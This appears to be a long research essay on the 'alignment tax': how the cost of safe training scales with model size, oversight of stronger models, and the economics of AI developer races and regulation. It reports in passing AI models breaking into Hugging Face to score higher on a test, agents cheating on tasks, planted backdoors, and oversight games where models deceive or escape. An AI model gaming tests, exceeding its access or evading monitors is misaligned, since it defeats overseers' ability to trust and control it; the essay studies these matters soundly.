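If alignment spending grows as total cost to the power 0.8, each tenfold increase in total cost multiplies alignment's share by 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. A share that starts at 10 per cent falls to 6.3 per cent after one tenfold increase and 2.5 per cent after three, although alignment spending has by then grown about 250-fold. With an exponent of 1.2, the share would instead rise to about 40 per cent after three increases.

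Meeting the criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be affordable. A method that always takes 10 per cent of the total cost fails it, but many developers could afford that. An exponent of 0.98 meets it, but the total cost would have to grow by a factor of 10^15 before the method's share halved. For the next few generations of models, the starting share and the exponent matter more than the eventual limit.

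Christiano wanted a strict standard partly because it is hard to predict how far an uncompetitive method will fall behind, and partly because a method that works with every training technique researchers can foresee is more likely to work with those they can't. If Shah is right that this standard may be neither attainable nor necessary, a competitiveness argument can meet a weaker one, but it must still show that the cost will stay bearable for the systems it covers.

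### The theory-practice gap

In *The theory-practice gap* (2021), Buck Shlegeris compares three levels of capability. The highest is the unaligned benchmark. The second is the most that known alignment methods could achieve if they worked perfectly, and the lowest is what developers will actually achieve with them. The theory-practice gap is the distance between the lower two.

Suppose the unaligned benchmark solves 90 of 100 tasks, a perfect version of the safe method solves 80, and the version a company has built solves 65. The theory-practice gap is the 15 tasks between the perfect version and the company's. Better engineering could close that gap, but the company's version would still solve 10 fewer tasks than the benchmark.

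Shlegeris expects those 10 tasks to exist because many alignment methods restrict a system to reasoning that people can follow with AI help. Some useful concepts may take people too long to understand, or be beyond them. A method could still produce a more capable system if good behaviour carries over from cases people can judge to cases they can't. This carryover seems more likely if a model has learned its concepts from human writing.

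The theory-practice gap has more mundane causes, such as the difficulty of checking the work of people who label data. The best way to build advanced AI might also leave no place for an overseer. If the best way were simulated evolution, for example, developers might have no way to add a trusted reward. An overseer may also be unable to work out whether any input would make a system misbehave. Shah would count some of these problems as limits on the ceiling rather than causes of the gap, but called the distinction fuzzy.

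The distinction matters for extrapolation because the two shortfalls can move in opposite directions. Most experiments on restricted training use tasks that people understand, so they mainly measure practical losses. Those losses may shrink as developers gain experience, which would look reassuring. But the ceiling may start to matter only when models rely on strategies that overseers can't understand.

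Some researchers doubt that such a ceiling exists. They think people can break any difficult problem into pieces small enough to understand, so people with enough AI help could match the unaligned benchmark.

Shah instead replied that developers will probably use a more capable method without being able to show that it stays aligned in every situation, and that it may still behave well in the situations that arise. A commenter objected that the most valuable work for advanced AI would put it in unfamiliar situations. Shah answered that whatever lets a system's abilities carry over to a new situation might also let its goals carry over, but saw no strong reason to expect either outcome. This is a reason to hope that the more capable method will turn out safe, which is weaker than showing that a safe method can compete with it.

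Another commenter argued that an aligned system only has to be much better than people at alignment research, even if it doesn't match the benchmark, because people could then leave the rest of the problem to it. A critic replied that the aligned system might have to race an unaligned one doing capabilities research, which is easier because progress is easier to measure. The commenter thought a long enough head start would solve this. If so, the safe method has to stay competitive only until AI can take over alignment research, though the developer still needs enough of a lead for that research to finish in time.

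### Overseeing stronger models

Developers might also align each new model with help from the one before it, so that the overseer is never far behind. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well this could work, using four games in which an overseer tries to stop a stronger model from deceiving it or escaping. They rated players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in 11. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability.

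| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | persuade a judge of its assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | hide its role from five other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | hide a fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

These estimates assume the best number of intermediate overseers. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

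Intermediate overseers help because each has a smaller gap to cover, but every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both players have equal general ability, and the target model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds half the time, so both succeed 25 per cent of the time. Four steps raise the overall chance of success to 33 per cent, and a fifth lowers it slightly.

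The trend depends on the task. In Debate, greater general ability improved judges but hardly improved debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote working backdoors. Engels and colleagues would therefore choose oversight tasks where overseers start with an advantage and gain more from added ability than attackers do.

The percentages aren't forecasts for real training. The researchers told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to people. They also measured how often oversight succeeds but not its cost. But if oversight succeeds less often with stronger models, a developer who wants the same level of safety has to pay for more checks or advance in smaller steps.

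### Costs measured across model sizes

Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size. Canale models this effort as

B(N) = aN^α

where N is the model's size, a sets the starting level and α is the exponent. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on safety falls when α is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

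One of Canale's two studies reanalysed data on small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The other corrected three faults in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, by training small additions to the weights.

| Fault corrected | Exponent for training compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a spam classifier | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
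| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Answers that favour power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated views | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

For the spam classifiers, the compute needed to reach the target fell from about 0.3 per cent of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03 per cent at the largest. Part of this fall may come from the training recipe, because the smaller classifiers went through more training rounds. The recipe also determined whether classifiers could reach the target at all, since none of any size resisted the stronger attack well enough after training against a weaker kind.

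The result for false answers is less encouraging than its exponent suggests, because larger models gave fewer false answers before any correction and so started closer to the target. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own rate of false answers, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.

The exponents for false answers and for power-seeking answers also rose when Canale left out the smallest models. At 72 billion parameters, the local exponent was about 1 for both, with wide uncertainty, so the share may have stopped falling by then. Canale proves that the exponent rises in this way when a total cost consists of several costs that grow at different rates. The slower-growing costs dominate in small models, so a forecast based on small models is too low.

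Suppose routine corrections take 9 per cent of a small model's budget and grow as the budget to the power 0.5, while difficult ones take 1 per cent and grow as the budget to the power 1.2. Over the first two tenfold increases in budget, the total share falls from 10 to 4.4 and then 3.4 per cent. Over the next two, it rises to 4.3 and then 6.4 per cent. Extrapolating a power law fitted to the first three sizes would give about 1.1 per cent for the last.

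The calculation may miss some faults. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, in five models. Trainers who knew the phrase removed the backdoor with at most 256 examples at every model size. Trainers who didn't know it removed the backdoor from only one of the five models, even with 4,096 examples. The published exponents also leave out the work of finding faults and testing the corrected models, which took 45 to 71 per cent of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

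A developer can also keep costs steady by letting models become less safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a standard preference-learning method, larger models gave harmful answers much more often. Introducing the examples in stages kept the rate between 2 and 8 per cent at all three sizes. The experiment used one run per model and doesn't compare costs, but it shows why a trend in cost is meaningful only if the level of safety stays the same.

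All these experiments corrected models that already had their skills, so they don't show how costs would grow if a developer used myopic training or debate from the start.

### A tax that rises before it falls

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as varying with how powerful a technology is. This reconciles two views of safety, as a problem that researchers solve once and as a cost that developers pay forever. The required spending could rise to a peak while researchers solve the main problems and then settle at a lower level. According to the paper, it would become constant once no important discoveries remained in either capability or safety. A short peak might be easier to accept than a long one, because people may be more willing to pay a large cost once.

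Cotton-Barratt expects the spending needed for AI safety to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. Systems about as capable as people have limited means of causing an existential catastrophe, so developers need to spend less on preventing one. By the time systems are far more capable than people, earlier systems may have worked out how to build minds that need little oversight. In between, AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to score automatically.

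Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this view and supports it with arguments rather than measurements. It is still a good reason not to assume that a low tax on current models will stay low for stronger ones, since the tax may be low partly because current models need less protection.

Developers might reduce the peak cost by using expensive methods selectively. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, suggests reserving specialised safe agents for the less than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 per cent of tasks, the total cost rises by 9 per cent. But stronger models may make more tasks dangerous, and if the safe agent had to handle 5 per cent of tasks, the total cost would rise by 45 per cent.

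### Costs carried between generations

A constant tax can also leave a developer further behind each time if its models help to build their successors. Suppose a safe model needs 10 per cent more resources than its rival to do the same research, and that handicap passes in full to the next model, which adds 10 per cent of its own. After five generations the safe developer needs

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

times as much as its rival, a disadvantage of about 61 per cent. At 2 per cent per generation it would be 10 per cent, and at 25 per cent it would be about 205 per cent.

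If each generation starts afresh, the extra cost does not compound. A developer who spends an extra 10 per cent on each of five models has spent 10 per cent more in total. In practice the handicap probably compounds only partly, because developers largely retrain each new model and can learn from their rivals' published research. If half of the accumulated handicap, measured on a logarithmic scale, passes to the next generation, it reaches about 20 per cent after five generations and never exceeds 21 per cent.

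The same mechanism can help a safe developer. If an aligned model makes alignment research cheaper, that saving carries over to later models, so the added cost of safe training may shrink with each generation. Anyone who extrapolates from a single generation should state how much of the cost and how much of the saving they expect to carry over.

### What to fix before extrapolating

Canale proposes that, before measuring a trend, researchers register the method, the safety target, the limit on lost capability, how they will measure cost, and how they will count models that never reach the target. Leaving those models out would make the method's cost look lowest where it had failed. Canale also proposes measuring cost in at least two ways and testing whether the trend holds against both a fixed attacker and one that grows stronger along with the model.

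Researchers also need to say which total they are comparing the cost with. If developers train larger models on proportionally more data, the training budget grows roughly as N², so a cost that grows as N^1.5 would be a shrinking share of it. The same cost would be a growing share if every model were trained on the same amount of data.

The measurements have to cover a wide range of sizes, and Canale asks for at least five models spanning a factor of 100. Even then, knowing the exponent to within 0.1 requires knowing the cost at each size to within about 11 per cent. This precision matters because extrapolation magnifies small errors. For agreeing with users, the exponent's interval is 0.62 to 1.05, so after another thousandfold growth the share could be anywhere from a fourteenth of its present level to 1.4 times that level.

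Before training the largest model, the researchers should use the smaller ones to predict the method's cost at that size, publish the prediction, and commit to several runs. In Canale's first run at 72 billion parameters, correcting agreement with users seemed to take many more examples than in smaller models, but two later runs needed no more than the models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers should also say how far beyond the largest model they will extrapolate, and which changes would require new measurements, such as a new way of training or tasks that the overseers can no longer judge.

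## How large a cost could a developer bear, and on what economic assumptions?

A reliable forecast of what a safe method will cost isn't enough to show whether developers can afford it. That also depends on the kind of competition they face, and a method that makes a system twice as expensive could succeed in some kinds but not in others.

### Three kinds of contest

Kokotajlo illustrated this with three imagined futures. In a sudden takeoff, a system that reaches some level of performance improves so fast that its owner gains control of the future. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days late. In a gradual takeover, billions of AI systems come to dominate the economy over several decades, and the designs with the best combination of price and performance spread furthest. In a final conflict, a few powerful factions scheme against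 each other for almost a decade, and the one with the cleverest AI advisers wins, largely regardless of their price.

For example, one hypothetical safe training method might double the cost of running a system, while another might delay its release by 100 days. Neither would make the finished system less capable.

| Contest | Doubled running cost | 100-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | passes, if the developer can raise the money | fails |
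| Gradual economic takeover | probably fails | passes |
| Final conflict | passes | probably passes |

Kokotajlo judged a real proposal in the same way: impact regularisation, which trains a system to avoid having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo suspected that it could compete in a gradual takeover but would do very badly in a final conflict, where an adviser to world leaders is useless if it avoids large effects.

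How much lost capability matters also depends on the kind of contest. As an illustration, Kokotajlo suggested that in a gradual takeover, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter, and in a final conflict, as much as cutting it to a hundredth. Anyone who calls a method "competitive with 20 per cent overhead" is therefore assuming a particular kind of contest.

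### What customers will tolerate

Today's market, in which several companies sell similar systems, most resembles the gradual takeover. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in such a market. If rivals start with equally capable pretrained models and safer training makes one model perform worse, customers who need the lost performance have a reason to switch. Businesses can switch easily if they use the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to it.

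Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

Sales data suggest that buyers are less sensitive to price than Leike feared. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They compared companies that sell access to the same open model, and estimated that a 1 per cent higher price reduces use by about 1.1 per cent. At that rate, a seller that charged 10 per cent more would lose about 10 per cent of its usage and almost none of its revenue. If buyers were about nine times as sensitive, the same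 seller would lose 60 per cent of its usage.

Buyers also pass up large savings. Open models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet they made up only about 25 to 45 per cent of usage on OpenRouter during 2025.

Leike was writing about the long run, however, and the estimate comes from day-to-day price changes. Some of the response to those changes also came from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a seller automatically. And buyers move quickly when a better model appears. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had all come out since February. A developer who can choose what form the tax takes may therefore do better to restore performance with extra inference compute and charge more than to sell a weaker model at the old price.

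How much buyers care about a model's performance depends on the work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the best available, while people buying translation or role-play used much weaker ones. A restriction that makes a model somewhat less capable would matter most in programming.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from the four leading companies were within 25 Elo points of each other in March 2026. A 25-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. A safe training method that slightly reduced a model's performance could therefore knock a company out of first place, though most users would barely notice the difference in any single answer.

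Even a small percentage increase in a developer's costs can be a large sum. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A safe training method that added 10 per cent to all of that spending would cost about $4 billion a year.

### When the system does alignment research

Leike expects a much larger tax to be bearable when an aligned system does alignment research, because such a system isn't competing for customers. Suppose the alignment work for each new generation of AI would cost 1 per cent as much as developing that generation. A tax of 1,000 per cent would make the work eleven times as expensive, or 11 per cent of the development cost. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

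If the untaxed work costs 1 per cent as much as the new system, the hundredfold tax makes it about as expensive as the system itself. To keep the taxed cost near 10 per cent, the untaxed work would have to cost about 0.1 per cent. The calculation also fails if the tax on customers' systems rises with each generation, because the developer's disadvantage then compounds.

Leike also considers the possibility that a fixed amount of work would solve alignment permanently. The size of the tax would then matter only if it made the total cost more than people could raise in time.

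Delay is harder to justify in either case, because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities. Spending more can't always prevent delay. If the safe system needs ten times the computation and the developer can't get more chips, the research takes ten times as long.

### Turning a cost into a delay

Because AI gets cheaper so quickly, one can express an extra cost as the time a developer would have to wait for falling prices to cancel it:

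delay in years = log(cost multiple) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A safe method that doubles the cost is then log 2 ÷ log 13 = 0.27 years behind, or about three months. A tenfold increase in cost puts it about 11 months behind, and a 10 per cent increase about two weeks.

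These figures depend heavily on how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and more slowly later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracks posted prices adjusted for quality and finds that they fall much more slowly, by 0.73 log points (a factor of about 2.1) a year.

| Yearly fall in price | Doubled cost | Tenfold cost |
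|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, when a score is new) | 2 months | 6 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 3 months | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years later) | 5 months | 18 months |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 11 months | 3 years 2 months |

The conversion estimates how long a developer takes to reach past performance at the past price, not how long it takes to catch up with the frontier. After three months, the company with the doubled cost can sell today's performance at today's price, but by then its rival will sell something better or cheaper. If both keep improving at the same rate, the company using the safe method stays three months behind.

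*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices have fallen steadily for cheap and mid-range models but barely at all for flagship models. Lost capability is therefore a better measure of delay for a company competing to have the best model. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a restriction that lowers a model's score by one point sets its developer back about 26 days.

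The conversion also assumes that the safe method gets cheaper as fast as its rivals. That is doubtful for a method that relies on human overseers, because their wages don't fall 13-fold a year. A commenter on the post by Roodman and Bye pointed out that investors are paying for some of the fall in prices by covering AI companies' losses. That part of the fall may not reflect any drop in the cost of running the models.

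Buyers who pay by the task may see no fall in price. Zhu finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Waiting would then not offset even a small tax for these buyers.

### Two companies in a race

A company's rivals can also affect how large a safety cost it can bear. *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives a simple example with two companies. Each can act safely, or take a risk that triples its payoff but has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

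| | Other company safe | Other company risky |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from acting safely | 1 | 0.5 |
| Payoff from taking the risk | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Each company does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with 0.75 instead of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

The example implies that if the risky method causes a disaster with probability δ, a company that cares only about its own payoff will voluntarily choose the safe method only if it gives up less than a share δ of that payoff. With a 1 per cent risk of disaster, it will accept a loss of up to 1 per cent. If both companies agreed to use the safe method, each would also escape the other's risk, so both would gain even if each lost up to about 2 per cent. Neither figure includes harm to anyone outside the two companies.

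Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let companies choose how much to spend on safety instead of making a single choice. Each company buys computation at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. These produce

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how well it scales. θ represents the safety tax, and when it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

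A company's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of the two companies' total performance. Its payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

where σ is the chance that neither company causes a disaster, the prize is worth 1, and d is what a disaster costs each company. Performance raises q, but it uses up computation and can lower σ. Safety spending raises σ, which benefits both companies.

Suppose α, β and θ are all 0.5, d is zero, and A is such that each company ends up with odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. In equilibrium, where neither company can gain by changing its own spending, each spends about 2 per cent of the prize on safety and 9 per cent on performance. Both avoid a disaster 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. They spend so little on safety partly because each company pays for all of its own safety work but gets only half the benefit, since half the time the disaster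 it prevents would have cost its rival the prize.

If the price of computation halves, both companies buy more of it and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 81 to 83 per cent. But if θ is 2 and the chance again starts at 81 per cent, halving the price lowers it to 78 per cent. The companies use the cheaper computation to improve performance, and the difficulty of achieving safety grows faster than their efforts to achieve it.

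Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical companies, cheaper computation increases the risk of disaster whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β. The reason is easiest to see if a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, because its safety odds are then multiplied by

c^(α − θβ)

This is less than 1 when θβ is greater than α. The researchers checked the rule by solving many numerical cases but did not prove it in general.

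The rule depends on the kind of exponent that Canale tried to measure. To keep the odds of safety constant as performance grows, a company has to increase safety computation in proportion to performance computation raised to the power θβ ÷ α. Cheaper computation helps safety if this exponent is below 1. Canale's central estimates were all below 1, but two of them had risen to about 1 at the largest model size. The estimates also covered only a few known faults, so they can't establish whether the exponent is below 1 for advanced AI.

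A developer with a large lead can more easily bear the cost of safety. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a model by one of its creators, safety tends to be highest when one company is far ahead. It can be especially low when a company is only slightly ahead, because the follower may give up safety to catch up. In practice, leads may not last long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

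### When a small lead decides everything

The race is much harsher in an earlier model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As Emery, Park and Trager describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance always wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

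Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, and its rival has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.1. The rival's performance is 0.5, so the leader must keep its own safety level below 0.3 to win, which means a disaster is more than 70 per cent likely. In general, the leader wins only if its safety level is below the sum of its capability lead and its rival's safety level.

In Armstrong's model, a company loses the whole race if a drop in performance lets its rival get ahead. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a company that performs at 60 against a rival's 70 still wins 46 per cent of the time. Their model seems more realistic for companies that sell to many customers, while Armstrong's suits a sudden takeoff better. A safe training method that lowers performance by a seventh could therefore stay competitive in Jensen's model but lose the race in Armstrong's.

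Emery and colleagues study the cases in between and find that races generally become more dangerous as small leads become more decisive. Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams take more risk when they know each other's capabilities, but Emery and colleagues find that this holds only in very decisive races. In less decisive races, this knowledge often makes the race safer, because teams that know they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

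Keeping the safety tax small may not be enough to stop developers from racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the better system gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Faster safety research makes it easier for them to hold back. But even when it advances at almost their maximum speed, so that holding back would slow them very little, there can still be an equilibrium in which both race.

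*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is bleaker about competition between countries, which it argues would push alignment down to the lowest workable level. The argument assumes that alignment slows the growth of capability, so it wouldn't apply to a method with an alignment tax of zero or less.

### When safety is worth paying for

Some buyers will pay for safety because it protects them. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. In their model, θ is then low or even negative, and companies have little to gain by skimping on safety.

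*State of AI* (2026) also finds that companies with critical tasks pay high prices for models they trust, and may prefer a more expensive model to a cheap but unpredictable one. This finding and the study by Demirer and colleagues both draw on OpenRouter usage, so they are not independent evidence about the wider market.

A reliable model can be cheaper overall even if it costs more to run. Another commenter on the post by Roodman and Bye argued that the price of real work includes retries, checks and the time of the person who signs off the result. Suppose a customer pays $10 for an agent's work and $90 for staff to check it. If a safe method doubles the agent's price but makes its work reliable enough to cut checking costs by a fifth, the total falls from $100 to $92, so the customer would accept a 100 per cent tax on the agent's price.

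Customers can reward only the safety they notice, though. A method that prevents hidden bugs may earn back its cost, but buyers have little reason to pay more for one that prevents a rare catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Liability could make companies count some of that harm. In the model, it would raise d, the cost of a disaster to each company. In the worked example with θ at 0.5, increasing d from zero to half the value of the prize raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 81 to 85 per cent, because each company spends more on safety. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability would have less effect on the largest disasters.

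Liability also leaves other reasons to race in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the incentive to race to three things: discounting (preferring profits sooner), the risk that each company imposes on others, and the contest itself. Making companies pay for harm reduces only the second.

### The assumptions to state

A competitiveness argument should state its economic assumptions precisely enough for a critic to dispute them. Suppose a company wants to show that it can afford a coding agent that needs 30 per cent more inference compute. It might write:

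| Subject | Stated assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Customers choose coding agents by price and performance | The agents also speed up AI research, so delay matters more than price |
| Share of the price | Compute makes up half the price, so the price rises by 15 per cent | Other costs, such as human oversight, rise too |
| Buyers | Usage falls by 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent on the price, a loss of about 14 per cent | At a sensitivity of 5, the company would lose half its usage |
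| Rate of progress | Prices fall 13-fold a year, so the tax equals about five weeks' delay | At Zhu's rate, it would equal more than four months |
| Rivals | They keep their present prices and safeguards | One drops its safeguards and releases a better agent |
| Disaster | The company pays for any damage its agent does | The damage exceeds what the company owns |
| Later models | The tax stays at 30 per cent and doesn't compound | Each agent helps to build the next, so the handicap carries over |

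## Who would have to accept the argument, and what would persuade them?

If a safe training method made a coding agent use 30 per cent more inference compute, a company that wanted to use the method would first have to convince its own executives, and later its rivals, customers, regulators and safety researchers. These groups don't all have to believe the same claim, and most of them could gain by rejecting it.

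### Inside the company

The people who plan and pay for the main training run have to believe that the method will work on their next model. They have the best evidence, because they can compare methods on their own pretrained model and look up every earlier attempt. But an unfamiliar method could spoil an extremely expensive run, and turning it down is the easiest way to avoid that risk.

The leaders who decide on safeguards at OpenAI also weigh safety against the company's other priorities. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

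Executives have recently accepted some substantial delays and expenses for safety. OpenAI paused its model training after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's safety monitoring now adds 20 per cent to compute overhead during development, and the company says it won't pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

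Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

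Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both could be right, because Anthropic's next product may arrive six weeks late while the research behind later models continues almost as before. A company that cites a delay to show how much a safe method slows it down should therefore say what is delayed.

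A shorter delay can matter more if it recurs. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A safe training method resembles this wait more than the six-week delay, because it adds overhead to every model. Executives who accept a single delay may still refuse a permanent 30 per cent overhead.

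### Rival developers

A rival has to believe that the method would be cheap to use on its own models, which may rely on different data, software and chips. It can test this if the company already using the method publishes enough detail. A rival that rejects the method can sell an unrestricted agent at a lower price, while the first company still pays for the method.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

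OpenAI's rules allow for competitive pressure. Fortune (2025) quotes a line that permits the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless rival could thus lead a more careful company to weaken its safeguards. If safe methods had a low alignment tax, OpenAI would have little reason to use this clause.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

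This is one executive's account, and interest in a practice doesn't mean a developer will adopt it, especially if it is burdensome. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the whole frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A rival is more likely to accept a burden if it can see that everyone else has accepted it too.

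Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have another reason for doubt. Their users can resume training without the restriction, or edit the weights, as Yoon and colleagues did to remove refusals. The maker would sacrifice something for safety that might not last, unless users preferred the safe version anyway. But because outsiders can retrain these models, their tests could provide much of the public evidence about a method, at least for smaller models.

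### Customers

Customers only have to believe that the agent does their work at an acceptable total price. They can check this on their own tasks, but they will find it much harder to compare safety.

Suppose one agent cheats on 1 per cent of tasks and another on 4 per cent. A customer would need about 420 tasks from each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and would have to read every solution closely enough to notice cheating. A large software company could do that, and an independent tester could do it once for everybody. But to be 95 per cent confident that an agent causes a serious accident less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester would have to run about 30,000 tasks without an accident. The tester would also have to assume that the agent behaves no better in tests than at work.

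Buyers could learn about everyday cheating from published comparisons of agents, but not much about rare disasters. A buyer who doubts the safety claim can keep buying the cheaper or more capable agent.

### Regulators

Before requiring a safe method, a regulator has to believe that the companies it regulates can afford the method and that companies outside its jurisdiction won't gain a dangerous lead. Most of the evidence would come from companies with a stake in the decision. Those that oppose the rule gain by exaggerating the cost, while those that already use the method gain by understating it, because the rule would mainly burden their rivals. A regulator that doubts the cost estimates can do nothing and so avoid blame for damaging the industry.

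The rules that companies now have to meet are mainly about danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It covers how to assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A developer could do all of this without measuring how much a safer training method would cost.

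The federal legislation that Amodei proposes has the same emphasis. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and pacing the frontier. A legislature that wanted evidence on cost could require developers to file any comparison they relied on when rejecting a safer method. That rule alone would give companies a reason never to make the comparison, so the law would also have to name methods that companies must test.

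### Safety researchers

Safety researchers have to believe that the same version of the method is both competitive and safe. People who developed a competing method may gain funding and standing if this one fails. They also have a better reason to be skeptical, because wrongly accepting an unsafe method could do far more harm than wrongly rejecting a safe one.

Tests of the finished model won't satisfy them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before outsiders would usually test a model. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

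Restricted training poses a further difficulty because its safety claim is about what training rewarded. MONA is safe only to the extent that observed outcomes don't influence the overseer's approval. A researcher can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether somebody quietly let the overseer see results to raise the score. The researcher would have to inspect the reward code and a sample of the approvals, and see how both changed while the team was tuning the method.

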